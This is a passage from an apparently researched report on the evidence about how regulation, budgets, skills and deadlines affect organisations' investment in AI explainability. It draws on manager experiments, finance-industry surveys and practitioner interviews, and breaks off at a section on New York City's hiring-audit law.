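The texts had no detectable effect on the total budget across the whole sample. Lee and colleagues suspected that some managers had answered in thousands of dollars, so they repeated the analysis with the 813 who gave figures of at least $10,000. Among these managers, the agency text appeared to raise the budget by more than a third, although the estimate was only borderline significant. Selecting managers by an answer they gave after reading the text also weakens the protection against bias random assignment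 provides.

The general regulation text led managers to shift the most money into strategy, but it barely changed how important they considered transparency. The privacy text had a larger estimated effect on the importance of transparency and almost none on strategy spending. These results give little support to the idea that regulation makes managers care about transparency and that they then set money aside for it.

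Interpretability was not one of the six budget categories either. The abstract by Cuéllar and colleagues describes the strategy spending as "including ethical issues", but the working paper defines the category only as developing an AI strategy compatible with the company's overall business strategy. A company would record buying an explanation tool under software, and teaching its staff to use SHAP under training. If anything, planned spending on both categories fell. The company would probably count building a more readable model as research and development, where planned spending did not change. The texts on existing law and privacy led managers to plan to employ more managers, but no text had a detectable effect on plans for technical workers, who would do much of the work on interpretability.

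### Differences between industries and firms

Retail managers reacted most strongly. Each of the four texts reduced their planned adoption by roughly a quarter. In healthcare, the general regulation text reduced planned adoption by about a sixth, while the text about the Food and Drug Administration had almost no effect. Automotive managers did not reduce their planned adoption, but there were only about 230 of them, with fewer than 50 in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

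The automotive managers made the largest changes to their budgets. They moved 7.7 percentage points into strategy after reading about general regulation, and 6.8 points after reading about an agency that wanted to remove barriers. Since they planned more strategy work even when the regulator promised to be lenient, the extra spending may be a response to changing rules in general rather than to the burden of compliance.

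Managers of small firms, which Lee and colleagues define as having revenue below $10 million, planned to use AI in roughly a fifth fewer processes after reading any of the texts. Managers of larger firms planned smaller reductions, none clearly different from zero. After reading about general regulation, managers of small firms also moved 5.8 percentage points of the budget into strategy and 4.6 points out of training, while managers of larger firms put 5.4 points more into hiring people to run AI systems.

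The experiment gives some reason to doubt that firmer rules would do most for interpretability in organisations with few resources. The managers of small firms responded partly by planning to use less AI, which would leave less to interpret. But many of the managers who reacted most strongly may not have realised that the law they were reading about would probably have exempted their firms. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal information on more than a million consumers, and the text they read left out these thresholds.

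### From stated plans to actual behaviour

Because the researchers assigned the texts at random, the experiment gives good evidence that information about regulation changes stated intentions. It did not track what the managers' firms later spent or expose anyone to an inspection or a fine. The managers answered within minutes of reading, and some may have guessed which answers the researchers expected. Those given the general regulation text read that they should expect the new law in 2020, but the later Brookings summary still described the bill as under debate.

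Two German experiments followed people for longer, although neither was about regulation. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave firms information about AI's productivity gains and its use in their industry. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who received the information had a lot of authority over decisions. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation raised tax advisers' plans to adopt AI by 13 per cent but had no visible effect on the vacancies they posted over the following months. Stated plans are therefore more informative when they come from someone who can carry them out, and only about 30 per cent of the managers in the US experiment were owners, partners or top executives.

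The US experiment also took place three years before the release of ChatGPT, and it asked about machine learning, computer vision and language processing rather than generative AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 US and British managers in November 2025. Around three-quarters reported that their teams used AI at least weekly. Managers who watched a two-minute video about AI displacing workers reported weaker intentions to adopt or promote AI than a control group, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A video about productivity gains had no clear effect on average.

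In the 2019 experiment, the general regulation text lowered planned adoption by about 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured adoption differently, but it suggests that managers still cut back on adopting AI when they receive discouraging news about it. Some of the reaction in 2019 may have had little to do with regulation specifically.

### Experiments on liability and enforcement

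No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the chance of an audit or the size of a penalty and then measured what firms or developers do about explainability. *AI devices and liability* (Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre, 2024) reports a similar laboratory experiment on penalties, which varied who was liable for accidents caused by an AI device but did not measure explainability. Liability reduced misbehaviour by the participants who played the AI provider and the producer, which fits the assumption in the economic models that firms behave better when they expect to pay for harm.

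*Policy alone is probably not the solution* provides more direct evidence on explainability, because it examined explanations that developers wrote. The 194 participants were graduate students, most of whom had internship, research or work experience in data science. Each was given a task of about eight hours to explain a device that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The researchers supplied a trained neural network, so the students worked on post-hoc explanation and did not choose between an opaque model and a readable one.

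In the first semester, 124 students each received one of six versions of a transparency policy, chosen at random. The versions differed in length and stated purpose, but this had almost no effect on what the students produced. In the next semester, 70 students all received a detailed policy, and their grades depended on whether they complied with it.

Grading increased compliance with most of the requirements the researchers checked, but only 20 per cent of the graded students stated which personal data the device had used, and 47 per cent provided a way to report misuse or harm. The explanations also remained hard to understand. With grading, 85.7 per cent of the explanations of individual diagnoses required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 87.7 per cent before. The only clear improvement in quality was that more explanations, especially in the handbooks for nurses, took account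 of how people would use the device.

The comparison between semesters was not randomised, and the second group also received clearer instructions about who would read the explanations. But the second policy left out a requirement to name the organisation responsible for the device, and this was one of the few items on which compliance did not rise, which suggests that grading mattered.

The students faced a grade rather than a fine, and they knew that somebody would check their work, whereas a firm may escape inspection. They also could not hire a specialist in writing for patients, as a company under pressure from a regulator might. The result is therefore better evidence of the risk of enforcing rules on people who lack expertise than of how a well-funded firm would respond.

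*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier exercise by some of the same researchers. A student with a policy background and another with a computer science background spent ten weeks drafting an explainability policy, trying to comply with it or get around it, and revising it. The team concluded that a clear, enforceable policy was achievable and that studies with human subjects were important evidence of compliance. The detailed policy in the later experiments called for evidence from developers that their documentation worked, but the students had eight hours for the whole assignment, which left little opportunity to test the documentation on nurses or patients.

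## Surveys of how many organisations use explanation methods and what stops them

Half of the financial firms in a recent worldwide survey use some method to explain their AI models. In a British survey from 2024, 81 per cent of the firms that used AI did so.

The worldwide figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the university research centre surveyed 203 fintechs (financial firms built around new technology), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 vendors that sell AI to such firms, and 130 regulators. The British figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Bank surveyed 118 firms jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers.

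Both figures measure explainability, not interpretability. A firm that answers yes applies a technique such as SHAP to at least some of its models.

### Why the two figures differ

Much of the gap between 50 and 81 per cent exists because the two percentages cover different firms. The British figure of 81 per cent covers only firms that use AI, while the worldwide figure of 50 per cent also includes firms that do not. In the British survey, 75 per cent of firms used AI, so about 61 per cent of all the firms that responded used explanation methods. In the worldwide survey, about 81 per cent of firms had adopted AI at some level, so at most about 62 per cent of the adopters used explanation methods.

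That leaves a difference of 11 points among all firms and nearly 20 among AI users. The two surveys covered different mixes of firms. Of the 118 British respondents, 50 were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. In the worldwide survey, 37 per cent of the firms had about 50 employees or fewer, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that smaller institutions make up a relatively high share of its sample. Firms in the British survey were also reporting to their own regulators. Although the published results are anonymous, a bank may hesitate to tell the Bank of England that it cannot explain its models.

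The worldwide figure also needs care because the same publication gives a different one. In a guest commentary, CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial inclusion, writes that only 23 per cent of firms are actively addressing the lack of explainability. The survey's own chart shows 170 of 340 firms using explanation methods. The other half is split between firms that do not use them and firms that were unsure or thought the question did not apply. One of those two groups is 23 per cent of the total, so CGAP may have quoted the wrong number.

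### Which methods firms use, and on what

Feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their overall effect on its predictions, was the most common method in the British survey at 72 per cent, followed by SHAP at 64 per cent. More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

Both leading methods suit models that take a fixed list of named inputs, such as income and debt. Such models were common in 2024, when gradient-boosted trees accounted for 32 per cent of the AI uses that firms reported and transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, for 10 per cent. The regulators published a fourth round of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, generative AI now makes up 56 per cent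 of the AI systems that firms reported. A ranking of inputs is much less informative about a system that reads a long document and writes a summary. The 81 per cent figure may therefore overstate how well firms can explain the systems they run today.

Even the 2024 figure does not show how many models each firm explained. A firm counts as a user whether it applies SHAP to one model or to all of them, and the large international banks had a median of 49 uses of AI each. A firm may have good reason to explain only some of its models. Firms rated 62 per cent of their uses of AI as low materiality (having little effect on the business or its customers) and only 16 per cent as high. It would be sensible for a bank to spend money on explaining its lending models but not the program that sorts its internal email. Neither survey shows whether firms choose in this way.

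Some firms that use explanation methods are probably not using them to look for discrimination, one of the methods' more important purposes. In the worldwide survey, half of the firms used explanation methods, but only 30 per cent monitored their models for bias or discrimination, and 65 per cent did not. Yet 42 per cent picked algorithmic bias as a leading risk. A firm that did look for discrimination with a general-purpose tool might still miss part of the problem, as in the credit study by Blattner and colleagues.

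### How many see poor explainability as a risk

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked regulators, vendors and firms about the main risks of AI in finance. Opaque models and lack of explainability were picked by 56 per cent of regulators, 43 per cent of vendors and 37 per cent of firms. Opacity ranked fourth among eight technical risks for regulators and sixth for firms. Both groups put data privacy first and unreliable outputs second.

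The 19-point gap between regulators and firms is the largest the Centre reports for any risk. But regulators picked more risks overall, averaging 4.3 of the eight technical risks against 3.6 for firms. If regulators had picked as few as firms did, with each risk's share of their picks unchanged, about 47 per cent would have picked opacity. So almost half of the gap may reflect regulators' greater worry about AI as a whole.

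Among regulators the Centre surveyed, 33 per cent rated explainability and interpretability as critical to their objectives and another 46 per cent rated them as important. This combined 79 per cent is not directly comparable with the 37 per cent of firms that picked opacity as a risk, because firms chose the most serious risks from a list instead of rating the importance of explainability on a scale.

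In 2024, the British survey asked firms to rate "appropriate transparency and explainability" as a constraint on their use of AI. Some 16 per cent called it a large constraint, 38 per cent a medium one and 25 per cent a small one. The share of firms with an explainability problem is therefore 16, 54 or 79 per cent, depending on whether one counts only large constraints, large and medium ones, or all three.

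In 2019, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 39 per cent of organisations recognised explainability as a risk and 21 per cent were addressing it, which gave some support to the common view that organisations see the problem and do little about it. In the worldwide survey of finance, more organisations used explanation methods (50 per cent) than named opacity as a leading risk (37 per cent). The two surveys used different questions and covered different organisations, so the contrast does not show a trend. But the finance figures suggest that organisations also use explanation methods for reasons other than worry about opacity. A lender might use SHAP for legal compliance or debugging. Or it might leave opacity off its list of leading risks because it thinks using SHAP has dealt with the problem.

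### Partial understanding and purchased models

The British survey's closest measure of interpretability was a question about how well firms understood the AI technologies they used. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46 per cent reported only partial understanding and 34 per cent complete understanding. So at least some firms that use explanation methods do not fully understand the systems they are explaining. Firms rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether those claiming complete understanding were right.

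The Bank of England attributes firms' partial understanding of the AI they use largely to models bought from others. These made up a third of AI uses in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. DIGIT reports that the share had reached 39 per cent by 2026. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share rose from 35 to 53 per cent in two years. In the same survey, 34 per cent of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a major constraint on adopting them.

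Laufer and colleagues' backfiring result assumes that a buyer can make up for what the developer leaves out, which is doubtful when a bank cannot see inside the model. In that case, spending more on its own interpretability work would not help the bank much, but more bargaining power over the vendor might.

Firms and regulators also disagree about who should bear the main responsibility for harm from AI. In the worldwide survey, 38 per cent of regulators chose the regulated financial institution, compared with 18 per cent of firms. Another 35 per cent of firms preferred to decide case by case. A firm that expects to share the blame with its vendor has less reason to pay for understanding the system it bought.

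### Money, skills, rules and time

Firms in both surveys reported what stops them from using AI, not what stops them from explaining their models, so their answers are only indirect evidence about explanation. The table gives the main obstacles in the worldwide survey. Vendors answered about their clients, and regulators about their own use of AI. A dash marks an obstacle that was not among the six most common for that group.

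| Obstacle to using AI | Firms | Vendors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people with AI skills | 41% | 30% | 47% |
| Data availability and quality | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Money and other resources | 29% | – | – |
| Technology and infrastructure | 28% | 45% | 45% |
| Measuring the effect and the return | 24% | 32% | – |
| Law and regulation | 23% | 24% | 35% |
| Training existing staff | 17% | – | 48% |

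Firms cite a lack of skills as an obstacle more often than a lack of money. The British survey is consistent with this. In it, 25 per cent of firms called a lack of talent a large constraint on their use of AI, the highest share for any non-regulatory constraint for which the Bank of England gives figures. The two obstacles overlap, however, because a firm that says it cannot find specialists may mean it cannot find them at the salary it offers.

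One question in the worldwide survey did concern skill in explanation specifically. Vendors rated their financial clients' expertise in using explainability tools, and 52 per cent described it as low or non-existent, while only 7 per cent called it high. Vendors may have a commercial interest in believing that their clients need help, but their rating is an outside opinion, unlike most of the other figures. It also fits the experiment in which students with some background in data science wrote explanations that nurses and patients could not have followed.

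Ramachandram and colleagues claim that organisations on tight budgets treat interpretability as a luxury, but this remains untested. In the worldwide survey, 53 per cent of firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI in total, which would leave little for specialists in explanation. The Centre divided its respondents by AI spending, number of employees and revenue, so its data could be used to test whether poorer firms use explanation methods less. But its chapter on risks gives the 50 per cent figure only for the industry as a whole.

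Firms that have the money may still struggle to justify spending it on explanation methods. About 55 per cent of firms, and 76 per cent of large ones, found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. The value of an explanation method is even harder to measure, because part of it comes from avoiding lawsuits and bad loans.

Law and regulation came sixth on firms' list of obstacles, yet 69 per cent of firms wanted regulators to prioritise clearer and more up-to-date guidance, more than chose any other option. These results may not conflict, because the second question asked only what regulators should do, and a firm can want better guidance even if the lack of it hasn't stopped its work.

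The British firms complained more about the burden of rules than about their clarity. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and 23 per cent of respondents found it too burdensome, while 13 per cent found it unclear. These answers also concern AI in general, so a firm that finds data protection law a burden may be thinking of consent forms rather than explanations.

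Ramachandram and colleagues mention deadlines alongside budgets, but deadlines are not among the leading obstacles in either survey, possibly because of the questions asked. A manager explaining why the company has not adopted AI is unlikely to cite a project deadline, while a developer who skipped the explanation work might well do so.

### What regulators lack

Regulators face shortages too. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked them what limited their monitoring of AI in finance, about two-thirds named a lack of internal expertise or resources, and about 42 per cent named the lack of standard metrics for fairness, explainability or risk. In poorer countries, 62 per cent of regulators lacked technical expertise in AI, compared with 41 per cent in advanced economies.

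If these answers are accurate, many regulators resemble the weak auditors whose checks push firms towards opacity in Lambin and Raizonville's model. Better tools could change that. The Bank for International Settlements is developing a prototype, Project Noor, with the FCA and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority that would let supervisors examine a bank's models themselves. At the project's workshops, some banks and regulators reported fairly mature use of explanation methods but no common standard for judging the results. Without one, a supervisor who receives SHAP values from one bank and a different kind of explanation from another has no agreed way to decide which bank understands its model better.

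Firms may also respond to supervision by writing policies, which cost less than checking a model every quarter and are easier to show to an inspector. In the 2026 British survey, 94 per cent of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had a firm-wide AI policy, set of principles or standard. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

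### Why regulated firms might explain more without regulation being the cause

Finance has more rules about explanation than most industries, but the surveys are weak evidence that these rules lead more firms to use explanation methods. The figures are 50 or 81 per cent for financial firms and McKinsey's 21 per cent for organisations in general. The surveys asked different questions at least five years apart, and even if they had asked the same question at the same time, the difference could have other causes.

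Some of the difference between financial firms and others would probably remain if current laws disappeared. Lenders already employ people to check their statistical models, and much of their data sits in tables with named columns, where SHAP is relatively easy to apply. Governments also tend to regulate decisions that greatly affect people, and firms have their own reasons to be careful with those decisions.

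A rule can also raise the share of AI-using firms that use explanation methods without any firm investing more. Suppose that ten lenders use AI and five of them use explanation methods. If a strict rule leads three of the other five to give up AI, the share rises from five in ten (50 per cent) to five in seven (71 per cent). The 2019 experiment with managers gives some reason to think this could happen, because managers who read about regulation planned to use less AI. A survey can avoid the problem by reporting the share of all firms that use explanation methods, as the worldwide survey does.

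Firms may not know whether their use of AI is regulated. In the worldwide survey, 65 per cent reported that both AI-specific and financial rules already applied to their use of AI, and 58 per cent reported that no AI requirements did. Firms could choose more than one answer, but these two contradict each other, and at least 76 of the 333 firms must have chosen both. Either those firms were confused or the published labels are wrong. In both cases, the firms' own answers are a poor basis for comparing regulated firms with unregulated ones.

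Better evidence would come from following the same firms before and after a rule took effect, along with similar firms that the rule did not cover. The British survey has been repeated since 2019, but its sample changes between rounds. It had 118 respondents in 2024 and 196 in 2026, and only 105 of the 2026 respondents completed the full survey. The 2026 round was open to any firm (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), and firms interested in AI are more likely to respond to an open invitation. The share of respondents using AI rose from 58 per cent in 2022 to 75 per cent in 2024 and 86 per cent in 2026, but the regulators caution that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparison.

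Most regulators elsewhere could not attempt the comparison. In the worldwide survey, 24 per cent of regulators collected data on how much firms use AI, and 16 per cent collected data on the risk and governance of firms' models. For each kind of data, 43 per cent had no plans to start collecting it within two years.

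## What practitioners say about budgets, deadlines and staff

Between April and November 2025, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed twenty people who work with AI in finance. Ten worked at banks, five at companies that sell AI, and the rest at consultancies, development banks and an electronic money firm. The researchers asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance. Their paper, *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, defines ease of understanding as how well decision-makers can grasp why a model produced a given output, so the study concerns explainability rather than interpretability.

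### Why the researchers did not add up the rankings

Evite and colleagues used the rankings to start a conversation, then analysed the reasons people gave. They did no statistics on the rankings. They had found the interviewees through contacts and recommendations, so an average would not have represented finance as a whole.

The interviews also showed that people ranked compliance low for different reasons. A project manager at one bank ranked it last because the prototype she worked with already limited the information it gave out. Others ranked it low because they expected their company to deal with the law before anyone discussed speed or cost. Averaging the ranks would have made these answers look like a lack of interest in compliance. The five items also overlap. One interviewee at an AI vendor said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly", and a firm with that view could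 rank compliance first and ease of understanding fourth, and still pay for explanations.

Interviews are good evidence of this kind of reasoning and of how a decision in one department affects another, but poor evidence of how common anything is. Five other interview studies bear on budgets, time and staff, but all six together cover only 79 people. Most of them work in Europe, and 35 come from two studies that cover only finance, where firms face more rules about explanation than most. Nobody checked the interviewees' accounts, and Evite and colleagues warn that such accounts may leave out abandoned projects and unreported compliance problems. Those may be the cases where a shortage of money or time mattered most.

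### Preconditions and practical limits

Evite and colleagues conclude that people in finance treat accuracy and compliance as preconditions. They call compliance a "hygiene factor", meaning a system must have it before other qualities count. On accuracy, a senior manager at one bank expected that a client who received a wrong answer would never use the tool again. Explanations must be accurate too. A project manager called an inaccurate explanation "a double issue", because it left him unable to tell what had happened.

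How easily staff can understand the system then determines whether they adopt it, while cost and speed limit what is feasible. The project manager who ranked compliance last said that without a budget, a plan "will simply not fly".

Her remark complicates the claim that organisations on tight budgets treat interpretability as a luxury. If a bank cannot use a model without explaining it, a shortage of money may stop the whole project rather than lead the bank to use an unexplained model. But this happens only if somebody refuses to approve an unexplained model.

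### Who asks how the model works

One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, described financial services as "regulated to death" and said that a system without explainability would not get approval. In her view, managers cannot cut explanation to save money, because they would have no product left to sell. She divides AI systems into four levels of autonomy and requires more rigorous explanation where the risk is higher, so the amount of work varies. For the same decision, a customer might learn only that their balance was too low, while a developer or auditor tracing it back through earlier steps would receive more technical detail.

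A senior manager at another AI vendor had the opposite experience in a less mature market. He said regulators in a more mature market would ask how the model works, but the "regime here is still weak" and he doesn't "really get the questions". An analyst at the electronic money firm called automated decisions a "gray area" that the authorities neither promote nor prohibit.

The contrast supports the idea that a rule changes behaviour mainly when somebody checks, but only weakly, because the two people also differ in their jobs and markets. The vendor said only that nobody asks him, so his company may still explain its models to clients.

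A developer's team at a bank in Asia built a credit model to choose clients for pre-approval. The model used the clients' financial history and everyday behaviour, such as app logins, cash machine use and card payments in shops. The developer reported that the bank's credit card base grew by 40 per cent, bringing in about $5 million in transactions, and that the risk stayed within the bank's limits. Evite and colleagues connect the case with earlier research, which found that technology firms lend more in countries with less strict banking regulation.

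The developer still had to explain the model to the bank's own business team. If he could not communicate what he was doing, he said, "no one will consume it". So a bank may invest in explanation even where regulation is light, because its staff have to accept the model before the bank can profit from it. However, the 40 per cent figure does not measure the value of the explanation, because nobody compared the model with a conventional scorecard or with the same model unexplained. Growth in the number of cards also does not show how many of the new customers later failed to pay.

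### Whether European supervisors forbid black boxes

Two project managers told Evite and colleagues that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks and complex boosting methods, in decision-making. If they were right, European banks could not use such models and would not need to decide how much to spend on explaining them. Both managers worked at the same bank, so they may have been describing a single internal policy.

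The ECB's guide to internal models does not contain such a ban. Banks use these models to calculate how much capital they must hold against their risks. The July 2025 version of the guide added a section on machine learning. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the section aims to ensure that models that use machine learning are adequately explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity. The ECB says in its answers to common questions that it added the section because the industry had asked for clarification. The guide has since changed again but retains the section, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

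Under the ECB's guide (2025), a bank may use machine learning if it can explain the model well enough and show that the extra complexity is worthwhile. The guide applies to models of credit, counterparty and market risk that need the ECB's permission, not to every automated decision a bank makes. It does not settle what the European Banking Authority expects.

The two managers may still have described their bank's practice correctly. A bank that must apply for permission, and does not know how much explanation the supervisor will accept, may find it cheaper to avoid complex models. Evite and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which organisations worried that complex models would bring long approval processes. Some of the interviews also took place before the ECB published the new section. A bank that thinks certain models are forbidden, for whatever reason, will not pay to explain them.

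### Who pays

Skouloudis and Venkatraman (2025), in *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services*, report 15 interviews in European finance about responsible AI, which includes fairness, security and accountability as well as explainability. Interviewees' estimates of the share of the budget spent on responsible AI ranged from 2 to 50 per cent, and three people refused to answer. Skouloudis and Venkatraman call the allocation arbitrary, but they do not specify which budget the percentages refer to. The interviewees had little confidence that their organisations were investing the right amount.

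A data manager at an insurer estimated that taking one AI application from a successful trial to full use costs £50,000 to £70,000. Explanation is only part of that cost. More than half of the firms in the worldwide finance survey spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, so a single application could take up most or all of their budget before they hired anyone to explain it.

Large firms also have to decide which department pays. Some interviewees were still working out how to fund an AI system after launch, including which budget cycle it belonged to and which business unit to charge. The cost of explanation is probably harder to assign, because data scientists do much of the work but the compliance department or the staff who deal with customers may gain the most from it, so each department can argue that another should pay. A manager at a French insurer pointed out that firms can also end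 up paying several times for similar services if they let every business unit develop its own AI.

Willingness to pay also changes over time. One bank project manager told Evite and colleagues that firms may ignore costs while they are enthusiastic about a new technology, and later demand figures for efficiency and savings in staff time. Explanation methods would be vulnerable at that stage because their value is hard to measure. Some of the people Skouloudis and Venkatraman interviewed were cautious from the start, and did not want to overinvest in sophisticated controls for generative AI in case its use stopped growing.

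Some explanations take a lot of computation to produce. A developer at a bank said that finding a counterfactual explanation takes "a very expensive search if it's a big model". For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from companies and universities who work with language models. The interviewees described high demands on computing power and memory, and considered the explanation methods they commonly used infeasible for the largest language models.

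Even so, people in these studies complained about money less than one might expect. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Only three mentioned limited resources as a challenge, while ten mentioned communicating with non-technical people.

The choice of interviewees may explain some of this, and a finance director might have given a different account. Habiba and colleagues spoke mainly to data scientists and engineers, who deal with confused colleagues every week but may never see the budget. Evite and colleagues note that most of their interviewees did not know the details of their company's finances.

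### Deadlines and delays

AI systems in finance can take months to approve. A risk and compliance officer at a Dutch pension fund told Skouloudis and Venkatraman that approval within eight weeks was "lucky and fast". Some trials take up to half a year, because the business unit and the data, privacy, security and legal teams all have to agree.

Long approvals can weaken the oversight they are meant to provide. An engineer at another Dutch pension fund described employees who start using AI tools without permission and then ask for a waiver, arguing that they have already invested time and money. A security officer at a bank said that when adoption runs ahead of governance, getting it back on track takes twice the effort. A strict approval process can therefore leave an organisation with some systems it has examined thoroughly and others it has not examined at all.

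Suppliers add to the pressure when they change their services. Interviewees complained that technology companies switch on new AI features by default, and one Dutch organisation blocked Microsoft's generative AI tools while its staff spent six months assessing the risks. After each change, the customer may have to revise its safeguards, and an explanation prepared for an earlier version of a purchased model may no longer describe the current one.

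The insurer's data manager, explaining why fairness in AI is tricky, said that people want to do things "quickly" rather than "properly". This is close to Ramachandram and colleagues' claim that aggressive timelines lead organisations to treat interpretability as a luxury, but the manager did not describe a team that cut its explanation work to meet a launch date.

Explanations have to be produced faster once a system is running than during development. While developing a system, a project manager at a bank was happy to "press a button in the evening and come in the morning" for the results. Staff who deal with cases and customers cannot wait that long. Financial crime investigators at one firm have to clear cases in one to three days, and another project manager doubted that anyone would use a tool that took an hour to respond. Practitioners in the language-processing study by Dhaini and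 colleagues also said that delays in generating explanations made systems less usable. A method that is good enough for testing a model can therefore be too slow for the people who use the model. The firm then needs a second, faster method or has to leave those users without explanations.

### Translating for colleagues

Few business staff can use the raw output of an explanation method. The developer of the alternative credit model showed his colleagues plots of SHAP values, which they could not understand because they "were so used to the regression coefficients" of older models.

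He responded by building what Evite and colleagues call a "translation layer". He went through the plots by hand and sorted the inputs' effects into linear, inverse and complex. This let the business team think about most of the model in familiar terms. However, a colleague learns little from the label "complex" except that the effect follows no simple pattern, and complex effects are a large part of what separates these models from a scorecard. The team also had to defend some surprising results, such as a personal loan counting against a client who had no credit card.

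Data scientists often do this translation themselves. One of the 14 practitioners Habiba and colleagues interviewed used custom dashboards for different audiences and said the lack of ready-made tools was the most significant challenge. Seven complained that there was no standard approach, so they had to decide again for each project what to explain and how. The hours this work takes are easy to leave out of a budget because they look like meetings and presentations rather than explainability work.

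Some firms have begun to use language models to write explanations of model outputs. An interviewee at an AI vendor described using them to make SHAP values "more humanly understandable". A senior manager at another vendor warned that these explanations may bear little relation to the model's actual input, and said that people have to keep checking them manually. The firm saves time on writing but needs someone who understands the original SHAP values well enough to notice a mistake.

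Technical staff need help from their colleagues too. In the language-processing interviews, Dhaini and colleagues heard about an engineer trying to interpret explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts. An engineer without medical knowledge may be unable to judge whether the highlighted words are sensible reasons, and may disregard the explanation. The company needs time from a doctor, or from somebody who knows both fields, rather than another data scientist.

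The chief information security officer of a Swiss investment bank told Skouloudis and Venkatraman that talent was already rare and that people with skills in both AI and governance were rarer still. If an organisation cannot recruit such people, its budget for explanation may go unspent or go to consultants.

### Vague rules and missing skills

A shortage of skills is a bigger problem when the law is unclear. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts about the EU AI Act between December 2024 and March 2025. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output appropriately, but gives little technical guidance on how. One expert said that few companies have the expertise to use advanced explanation methods. Another complained that the Act does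 not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable.

Several of the experts feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations. This is plausible, because a company that lacks the skill to judge explanations, and whose duty is too vague to show which ones the regulator will accept, has good reason to choose the cheapest. The students who explained a medical device for a grade similarly met more of the written requirements without making their explanations much easier to understand.

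The Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so the experts were predicting how companies would behave. Some worked as consultants or sold AI software, which gave them a commercial reason to think that companies need outside help. The experts wanted clearer standards for each industry, and regulatory sandboxes where companies could test their approach to compliance under a regulator's supervision. Clearer standards would help a company decide what to buy, but the company would still need someone who could judge the result.

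### When companies drop the explanation, and when they drop the model

Of the 15 people interviewed in the language-processing study, seven treated explainability as a main requirement in their work, five treated it as an additional feature, and three had not considered it. The seven included people working on finance, medicine and matching job applicants to vacancies. Many interviewees thought the conflict between performance and explainability mattered less in low-stakes uses, where performance came first.

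Companies also hold back explanations for security reasons. Nine of the 14 practitioners interviewed by Habiba and colleagues described a conflict between explainability and security or privacy. Fewer mentioned accuracy or computing resources. One, discussing car insurance claims, feared that detailed explanations would help fraudsters, but accepted that customers might still be owed some explanation. More money would not remove this conflict, but a company could give its own investigators a fuller explanation than it gives the claimant.

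Companies also have reason to stop investing when the tools disappoint the people who use them. In the language-processing study, 11 of the 15 interviewees said their explanation methods were not sufficient for their purposes. They had no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation, and some of the software they relied on was poorly maintained. A manager who hears this from the company's own specialists may reasonably hesitate to pay for more of these tools.

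Some companies give up complex models to keep their systems explainable. "We have to scale down to make it explainable," one data scientist told Habiba and colleagues. Two others, both in the car industry, said that a lack of explainability leads companies to scale back their more complex models. A company that does this may spend nothing on explanation software but accept lower accuracy for the sake of interpretability, so its spending on tools would understate how much it invests.

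A simpler model can also be cheaper for an organisation without specialists. *Fairness and Accountability in AI-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Urrutia-Onate, Bollain and colleagues, examines how organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones, use AI for social and environmental goals. Interviewees described tight budgets and difficulty hiring data scientists, and one said her organisation lacked the expertise to interpret complex outputs. The researchers suggest that "white-box" tools, which people can understand directly, might suit smaller organisations better.

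Here a lack of money and staff is a reason to choose a readable model, which is almost the reverse of the claim that interpretability is a luxury. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from only seven interviewees. Several of them worked at large organisations, and the one who lacked expertise managed finances at a higher-education institution rather than a small firm. Smaller organisations also relied on outside suppliers for AI, so they can choose a readable model only if a supplier offers one.

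## What employers and agencies disclosed when checks were weak

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish an independent audit of them. Researchers can therefore count published audits instead of relying on what managers planned or remembered. These counts measure public disclosure rather than work on interpretability, because an auditor can use a table of a tool's decisions to calculate how often it selects men and women without anyone knowing how it reaches those decisions.

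This evidence is still relevant to enforcement. A missing web page is much easier to notice than a model that nobody understands, so if employers can neglect a duty to publish at little risk, they could probably neglect a duty to understand their models even more easily.

### What Local Law 144 requires

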